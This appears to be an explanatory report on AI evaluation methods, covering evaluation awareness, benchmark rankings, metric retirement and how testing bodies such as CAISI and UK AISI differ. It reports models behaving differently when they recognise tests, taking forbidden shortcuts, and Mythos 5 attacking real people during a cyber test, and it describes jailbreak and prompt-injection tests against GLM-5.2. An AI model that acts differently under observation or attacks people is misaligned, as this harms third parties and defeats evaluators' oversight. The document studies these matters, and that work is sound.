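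In its own audits, Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal states and, in 43% of transcripts, linked the model's recognition of a test to a concrete choice it made. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company said little or nothing about whether this recognition made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

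In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports a large improvement in situational awareness, based on a small experiment with a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%. peralice calls the comparison very tentative because it covers one task and took only a couple of days.

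Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct. An evaluator therefore can't assume that models do better in tests than in real use, or correct for recognition by subtracting a fixed amount.

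Improvements between models are hard to interpret when the models may be able to tell they are being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer Claude models behaved better because of training or because they recognised the test.

Bad behaviour in a test is still important evidence. During a UK AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the situation and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. An evaluator who had dismissed such attacks because the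 model thought its targets were simulated would have missed a real danger.

One remedy is to rely less on staged tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with monitoring during training and deployment, and with audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. Monitoring real use avoids much of the problem, but it raises privacy concerns, and some harm may occur before anyone notices. Outside evaluators also rarely have data on real use.

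The benefits office can make a similar check in its field study. Model B referred 15% of the test questions to a caseworker. If it refers a much smaller share of real letters of similar difficulty, staff should rely on the field study rather than the test.

### Rankings that outlast scores

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt accepts the usual criticisms of benchmarks but argues that their rankings often remain reliable when the scores do not. His evidence comes mainly from image recognition. Developers competed for nearly a decade on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, yet models that did better on it also tended to do better on other data sets. Their ranking largely matched the one on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in only ten classes.

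Researchers built ImageNot, a noisy web data set the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different from it as they could make it. When they trained the main models of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy figures, by contrast, do not carry over even between similar data sets.

Some faults change models' scores but not their ranking. For example, if a random tenth of an answer key is wrong, models that should score 90% and 80% will score about 81% and 72%.

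Hardt recognises that language models are a harder case. Every model in the ImageNot experiment learned from the same data, but language models learn from different data, much of it undisclosed, so contamination may help one model and not another. He compares a model helped in this way to a weaker student who has prepared better for the exam. His remedy is to train all the models on the same task-specific data just before testing. This requires access to each model's training, which outsiders often lack. It also measures what a model can learn to do, whereas a buyer may want to know how it performs as sold. Rankings that combine many varied tasks are also less stable.

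Hardt's evidence is good reason to trust an old benchmark's ranking more than its scores when the benchmark's faults affect every model in about the same way. It is less reassuring about language model leaderboards, because private variants, cheating and models recognizing tests can help some models more than others. A ranking is also not enough for the benefits office, which needs to know how many wrong letters even the better model will send.

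### When to revise or retire a metric

A sensible rule is to revise or retire a metric when its known faults could change the decision it informs. Under the office's penalty score, B leads by 285 points to 175 across the 500 questions. Changing one reply from wrong to right adds 4 points, so B would stay ahead unless at least 28 of A's 75 answers marked wrong were actually right and none of B's were. A leads on accuracy by only 10 questions, so 11 marking errors in A's favour would reverse that lead.

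What the evaluator should do depends on the fault:

- If particular items are faulty, correct or remove them, score the old replies again and give the benchmark a new version number.
- If a fault affects all models about equally, keep the ranking but stop quoting the scores as measures of performance.
- If a fault helps some models more than others by an unknown amount, stop using the metric to compare them until there are results on fresh items.
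- If the best models are too close to the maximum to separate, move them to a harder test and keep the old one for weaker models.

Evaluators should run a new metric alongside the old one on several models before they switch. Without that overlap, nobody can tell whether a change in scores comes from the models or the metric, and there is no way to link old and new benchmarks in a combined index. Evaluators should also decide in advance when to check a metric and what would show that it has failed, so that a seller who dislikes a result cannot simply declare the test out of date.

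The office decides to check its reference answers whenever benefit rules change and to replace 100 of its 500 letters each year. Before it retires the old letters, it tests both models on the old and new sets.

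## How testing bodies differ in what they measure and how

The benefits office can write its own questions about benefits, but its staff cannot test a model's skill at cyberattacks or time programmers on 30-hour tasks. It relies on outside testing bodies for such information, and these bodies differ in the questions they set out to answer.

| Body | Question it answers | Main dimensions | Usual test form | Who sees the items | What it publishes | Who pays |
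|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | How dangerous are leading models, and do their safeguards work? | Cyber, chemical and biological skills, autonomy, safeguards | Agent tasks, adversarial testing, some trials with people | Mostly the institute | Reports on some models, trend reports, software | UK government |
| CAISI (US) | How do American and foreign models compare, and do they threaten national security? | General capability, cyber, biology, agent security, safeguards, cost | Automated benchmarks, agent tasks | Everyone for some, CAISI for others | Reports on Chinese models, guidance | US government |
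| Singapore's institute | Do safeguards work in finished systems and in many languages? | Multilingual safety, data leaks, fraud | Adversarial prompts, agent tasks | Varies by exercise | Joint test reports, guidance | Singapore's government |
| Japan's institute | Are AI systems safe to use in Japan? | General safety, cyber skills | Automated tests, adversarial testing | Varies by exercise | Guides, notes on particular models | Japan's government |
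| EU AI Office | Do developers meet their legal duties? | Chemical and biological risk, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation | Review of developers' own tests | Developers, and the Office on request | Guidance, while developers' reports stay confidential | EU budget |
| METR | How much can agents do without people? | Autonomy, AI research skills | Agent tasks timed on people | Mostly METR, with some public tasks | Time horizons, assessments of developers | Donors |
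| Epoch AI | How fast is AI improving? | General capability, mathematics | Automated benchmarks | Everyone for some, Epoch AI and sponsors for others | Scores, an index, analysis | Grants and commissions |
| Artificial Analysis | Which model should a business buy? | Capability, hallucination, price, speed | Automated benchmarks, agent tasks | Everyone for some, the company for others | An index, scores, its method | Business customers |
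| MLCommons | Does a chatbot respond safely to hazardous requests? | Twelve kinds of hazard | Single prompts, graded by language models | Everyone for practice prompts, MLCommons for the official ones | Grades from "poor" to "excellent" | Members, many of them technology companies |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Has any model crossed a danger line? | Cyber, biology and chemistry, manipulation, deception, loss of control | Automated benchmarks, agent tasks | Varies by test | Risk reports | Mainly the Chinese state |

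Funding helps explain what testing bodies choose to measure. Artificial Analysis reports price and speed because its customers need to know them, while governments fund tests of biological danger, which few individual buyers would pay for. MLCommons takes money from some of the companies whose models it grades. METR accepts no payment from developers for its evaluations but needs their cooperation to test unreleased models. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's AI safety institute wants evaluators to disclose such relationships so that readers can decide whether to look for independent confirmation.

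Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past the safeguards of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. They published this through Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. Government testing supports their view that GLM-5.3 is good at cyberattacks: Japan's AI safety institute found it more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). That result does not confirm the comparison with Claude's safeguards, from which Anthropic has the most to gain.

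Chinese and Western testing bodies measure many of the same risks. A 2025 risk report by Shanghai AI Laboratory covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and AI research without human control, all of which Western institutes also study. For each risk, it set a yellow line as an early warning and a red line as a limit, and it found that no model had crossed a red line. CAISI's comparisons between countries don't show whether a model has crossed such a limit, since a model can be well behind its rivals and still be dangerous.

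### Dimensions set by a government

The White House sets part of what CAISI measures. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for evaluating leading Chinese models for censorship and alignment with Communist Party talking points (NIST, 2026). CAISI first evaluated DeepSeek's models that September. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that they lagged behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption, and warned about censorship.

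In December 2025 CAISI gave Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, a "CCP alignment score". NIST defines this as the average percentage of party talking points that a model agrees with when it answers questions from a fixed set. The definition is clear, but the score does not measure whether a model repeats other governments' talking points, which someone who wants a politically neutral model would also want to know. CAISI had also enlarged the set of questions since September, so the December scores are not comparable with the earlier ones.

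CAISI's reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, published between May and July 2026, omit the score and concentrate on capability, cost and security. Its latest evaluation of a Chinese model, on 17 September, covered GLM-5.3's cyber skills. According to Fasano and colleagues, CAISI judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download). The political dimension could still return, because NIST has renamed the centre and its new description, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes assessing "malign foreign influence" from adversaries' systems.

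The same description includes assessing international competition in AI among the centre's tasks. Its headline finding is therefore often how far a Chinese model trails American ones, which a company choosing between two products does not need to know. For example, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model as equal in overall capability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On PortBench, CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%.

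### Was DeepSeek V4 eight months behind?

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May drew more criticism. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objects that CAISI's chart shows a widening gap between the United States and China, while the Artificial Analysis index shows a fairly steady one. It adds that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda".

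*Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) attributes the size of the gap to three of the nine benchmarks. CAISI's scores for V4 and Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models DeepSeek considered comparable, are consistent with this.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 | Opus 4.6 | V4's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | −17 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | 44% | 60% | −16 |
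| CTF-Archive-Diamond (security puzzles) | 32% | 46% | −14 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 74% | 79% | −5 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% | −1 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | +1 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74% | 72% | +2 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96% | 94% | +2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | +5 |

This pattern does not show that CAISI's estimate is wrong. Both models score above 90% on all three mathematics tests, so a real difference between them would have to appear on harder tasks. DeepSeek also had little or no opportunity to train on PortBench or the semi-private puzzles. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it had the results, so it could not have picked them because V4 did badly on them.

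The cyber score is weaker evidence because CAISI ran V4 on only some of the CTF-Archive tasks, estimated the rest, and lists no other cyber result for V4. CAISI weights its five domains equally, so this one estimate counts as much as the three mathematics tests together.

Brand and Lambert report that open models have trailed closed ones by roughly three to seven months on Epoch AI's index, which is not far from CAISI's figure of eight. The claim that the gap is widening is less secure. An evaluator can measure a lag in months just by finding the older model with a similar score, but comparing gaps in index points at different dates requires a scale with equal units, and nobody has shown that CAISI's scale has them.

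The Decoder is right that politics influences which models CAISI tests and what it compares them with. There is less reason to think that politics influenced the scores. CAISI checked its set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond. It also reported that on five of seven benchmarks, V4 was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model it judged most comparable.

### Secret items against reproducibility

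In July 2026 NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary programme that tests models on unpublished data. According to Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, organisations submit datasets with a meaningful task for each, and developers submit their models. NIST tests the models in an isolated environment with common data, metrics and scoring. Testing is due to begin in August with image analysis tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

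This arrangement makes contamination unlikely and lets developers compare their results, but outsiders cannot check the answer key. Anyone can find the mistake in GSM8K's problem about cans of soda because the benchmark's questions and answers are public. A similar mistake in AITE could lower the scores of the best models for years without anyone outside the programme noticing.

As a compromise, ISED recommends publishing some items and holding back the rest. If a model does much better on the published items, it has probably trained on them. Evaluators still disagree about how much to hold back. Developers can use published items to generate similar ones for training, so ISED thinks only withholding a large share will reduce contamination substantially. For dangerous subjects such as weapons, it suggests describing how the evaluator created and validated the items, possibly with some artificial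 examples.

A trusted second body can also run the secret test. CAISI has agreements with organisations including METR, Scale AI and RAND that cover access to private benchmarks and the sharing of versions CAISI has improved. Such agreements make some replication possible while the benchmarks stay private.

Readers also need to know who can see a benchmark's unpublished items. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, and has access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI disclosed the funding only in December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced a record score, and later acknowledged that it should have been more open. It withholds some solutions from OpenAI as a check.

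### Many models or one in depth

Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI can compare many models because most of their tests run automatically. A government institute may instead spend weeks on one model, and CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 contains two examples of what the extra work can reveal.

CAISI first sent GLM-5.2 30 openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past safeguards). CAISI then gave it ten long tasks that required developing an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. The model never refused during these tasks, although each could run for up to 300 turns. Its safeguards would have looked much stronger if CAISI had tested only the single requests.

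The other example is hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks, with four malicious goals and three hiding places: emails, calendar events and documents. None worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI also had an automated system search for new attacks suited to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these attempts than other open-weight models, but fewer than the American models. This test simulates a determined attacker more realistically, but it took more work, so CAISI covered only one goal and one hiding place.

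According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), France's institute advises evaluators who cannot do everything to decide first which results would change the next step. It then recommends running light tests, followed by deeper ones if the results give cause for concern. This is sensible for most purposes, but GLM-5.2's refusals show the risk of stopping after a reassuring light test. If a failure would be serious, the evaluator should run at least one deeper test even when the light tests raise no concerns.

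### Access against freedom to publish

Evaluators need a developer's help to test a model before its release or without its safeguards. According to NIST's presentation, CAISI's agreements with developers give it privileged access before and after release and waive the terms of service that would otherwise forbid attacks on the model. The agreements also provide for sharing results confidentially, to improve safeguards and test methods. Defense One reports that in May 2026 the Commerce Department announced a renegotiated agreement with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

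CAISI needs no such agreement for an open-weight model. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, so Z.ai never received the questions and had no control over the report. Since CAISI took its current form in June 2025, every evaluation of a named model on NIST's list of updates has been of a Chinese model, with American models appearing mainly as comparisons. CAISI's mandate and its freedom to test open-weight models without an agreement help explain this pattern. The pattern does not establish that CAISI has found fewer problems in American models, because it may have reported those problems only to the developers.

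When a testing body runs a model independently, its results may not apply to the product that most people use. CAISI tested a downloaded copy of Z.ai's model, and it warns that tests through Z.ai's own service might give different results, especially for security and safeguards.

Special access can also make a score hard to interpret. CAISI ran its capability tests on versions of the American models without system-level safeguards, such as filters, so that refusals would not lower their scores. The public cannot use those versions. CAISI ran its safeguard tests on the public versions, so the two results do not describe a single product with both the measured capability and the measured safeguards.

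When METR was given access to Anthropic in October, redactions kept readers from checking much of METR's evidence. For conflicts like this, ISED proposes giving different audiences different amounts of detail. The public would get enough to understand the results, trusted governments would get more sensitive material, and developers would get a full account of the weaknesses in their models. But a developer could call an embarrassing result sensitive. An agreement can guard against this by letting the evaluator withhold how an attack works but not how often it succeeds.

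### One protocol or a set-up for each model

When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4, it controlled the token budget and the agent software on every benchmark to make the results comparable. It used the basic agent that comes with Inspect. Brand and Lambert object that developers train models to work with more elaborate software, such as Claude Code, and that a basic agent does not bring out a model's full ability. They point out that such tests suggest models cannot yet rewrite an application in another language, although someone has already moved Bun, a programming tool, from Zig to Rust, changing a million lines of code.

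The objection is strongest for PortBench, which tests this kind of work. But better software would probably help American models too, so it wouldn't necessarily narrow the gap. Brand thinks the best open models are close to closed ones in real use, while Lambert thinks closed models have a larger lead.

CAISI adapts some of its tests by using the settings that developers recommend, and for the mathematics tests in July it used a prompt supplied by Z.ai. Without the prompt, scores were 5–10% lower, which is enough to change a ranking. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on OTIS-AIME and DeepSeek V4 scored 97.1%, but a score 5% lower would have put GLM-5.2 below 94%. Their ranking on this test therefore depends on the prompt, unless V4 benefits from it as well.

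As with token limits, an evaluator with enough money can run the test with both common software and the developer's preferred software, and publish both scores. If the scores are close, a buyer can worry less about the set-up.

### The same test in different hands

Government institutes have run several joint exercises to compare their methods. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, hallucinations and multilingual ability.

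Singapore led a joint testing exercise in 2025 with two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. The participants tested them in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, but the reliability of the LLM judge also varied, so some of the apparent differences could have come from the judge. The participants called for clearer instructions for human annotators and translations that suit the local culture.

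A third exercise, later in 2025, tested agents for data leaks, fraud and cyberattacks. Its participants were more interested in problems with the tests than in the models' scores.

The British and American institutes worked together again on the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which they published a week after the model's release. One test was The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated company network.

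| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
| ExploitBench tasks with full control of the target program | 0 of 41 | Not stated | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. The institutes conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has a way in, but note that real networks may have active defenders, which the simulation lacks. They could run only a few tests because of how the model was hosted. Their estimate of its overall cyber capability comes from ExploitBench alone, so it has a wider margin of error than their estimates for other models.

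GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench, but two weeks earlier CAISI had reported a score of 21.4%, with a margin of 0.9 points. The reports do not explain the difference, but CAISI had rebuilt the benchmark to run in Inspect, so different software or settings could be responsible. Kimi K3 is ahead on either figure, but a difference of this size would change the result of many closer comparisons. CAISI also warns that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, agent software and token budgets. Its version has 489 tasks instead of the usual 500.

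Institutes can also reach different conclusions by using different tests. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched the cyber skills of Claude Opus 4.6, a model about four months older. Britain's AISI agreed on narrow cyber tasks, but on another kind of test it found that GLM-5.2 matched only Opus 4.5, which was about seven months older. Both findings could be right, since a model may be better at separate steps than at putting them together. But the difference between four and seven months could easily change a government's decision about how soon to prepare for attacks.

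### What the institutes agree on

The international network published a set of agreed principles on 13 February 2026, after a meeting in San Diego the previous December. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of agreement:

- Evaluators should specify what an evaluation is for before they develop or run it.
- They should explain their methods and choices well enough for others to repeat the work in principle.
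- They should adapt the set-up to the aim, which may be to measure the best a model can do or how it performs in expected use.
- They should check quality during both the design and the results stages, for example by reading transcripts, even when money is short.
- They should describe each evaluation separately, including the elicitation.
- They should make the main findings clear to people who are not specialists.
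- They should strengthen validity by reporting uncertainty and by making tests resemble real use.
- They should consider how models perform in different languages and cultures.

These principles are sound but general. They set no minimum number of test items and no limit on how much of a test an evaluator may keep secret. An institute can also agree to a principle without applying it everywhere. For instance, the network warns that safeguards may work differently depending on where people use a system, but CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 has no section comparing the model's safeguards in Chinese and English.

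No Chinese institute belongs to the network, and its members have political as well as technical aims. According to CAISI's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the American centre takes part to advance practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

The network also listed five open questions, and some members have since published their own answers:

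- **Should evaluations use risk models?** Some third-party evaluators use them to connect a test to a concrete harm, but people at the San Diego meeting noted that evaluations do not always measure risk, for example when they run a model on a public benchmark.
- **What should evaluators prioritise?** France's institute answers that they should start with the decision the work will inform.
- **What information should they share?** Canada's institute argues for openness by default, with exceptions for dangerous details and for items that could leak into training data.
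- **How flexible should report templates be?** Members agreed that templates could be useful, but not on how much they should standardise. ISED worries that rigid ones could encourage gaming or limit innovation.
- **How should evaluators test whole systems?** Singapore's institute recommends realistic test environments and metrics that cover how a system reached an outcome as well as the outcome itself. It would combine fixed rules, LLM judges and human graders.

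The network's detailed guidance of July 2026, *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026), covers less ground than the principles. It deals with existing automated tests, both multiple-choice and open-ended. It leaves out agent tasks, adversarial testing, tests of propensity and uplift studies, the kinds of testing institutes most need for judging danger. The network intends to pay particular attention to agents next.

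### What the EU's code requires

The network's principles are voluntary for everyone. Signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is also voluntary, but developers who sign its safety and security chapter commit to particular standards for testing their most capable models. Meta declined to sign the Code when it came out in July 2025.

The Code requires three things of an evaluation:

- **Internal validity:** the result is accurate for the test setting and free of methodological flaws that could undermine it.
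- **External validity:** the result is a suitable guide to how the model behaves outside the test.
- **Reproducibility:** others would get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

Elicitation must at least match what people who misuse the model could realistically achieve. A developer that tests its model with a basic agent would fall short if attackers could easily build a better one. The Code also commits developers to using independent outside evaluators. The two main exceptions are when the model is similarly safe to one that has already gone through the process, and when the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

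Developers send the AI Office a report on each model with their results. They have to publish only a summary, and only when one is needed to assess or reduce the risks. This eases the conflict between secrecy and reproducibility, because a regulator can examine details that would be unsafe to publish. It does little for a buyer such as the benefits office. The Code is concerned with large-scale risks, so a model could satisfy it and still give citizens the wrong deadline.

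### How the benefits office reports its own test

For its comparison of Models A and B, the office keeps the 500 letters secret while it is using them, but publishes the rubric, the number of letters on each topic and a few invented examples. Each year it replaces 100 letters and publishes the old ones with their reference answers, after removing personal details. Outsiders can then look for mistakes, although a year late.

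The seller of Model A offers the office early access to its next version if the seller can approve the report first. Staff refuse to let the seller approve the findings, but agree to withhold the details of any successful attack on claimants' data until the seller has fixed the weakness. They will still publish that the model failed.

Finally, staff ask the neighbouring office to run both models on 100 of the letters, under an agreement not to share them. That office first uses the same instructions and settings as the staff, then its own. If its first results differ from the staff's by more than chance would explain, the written procedure probably leaves something out. If only the second results differ, the scores depend on the set-up, and staff have to say so in the report.
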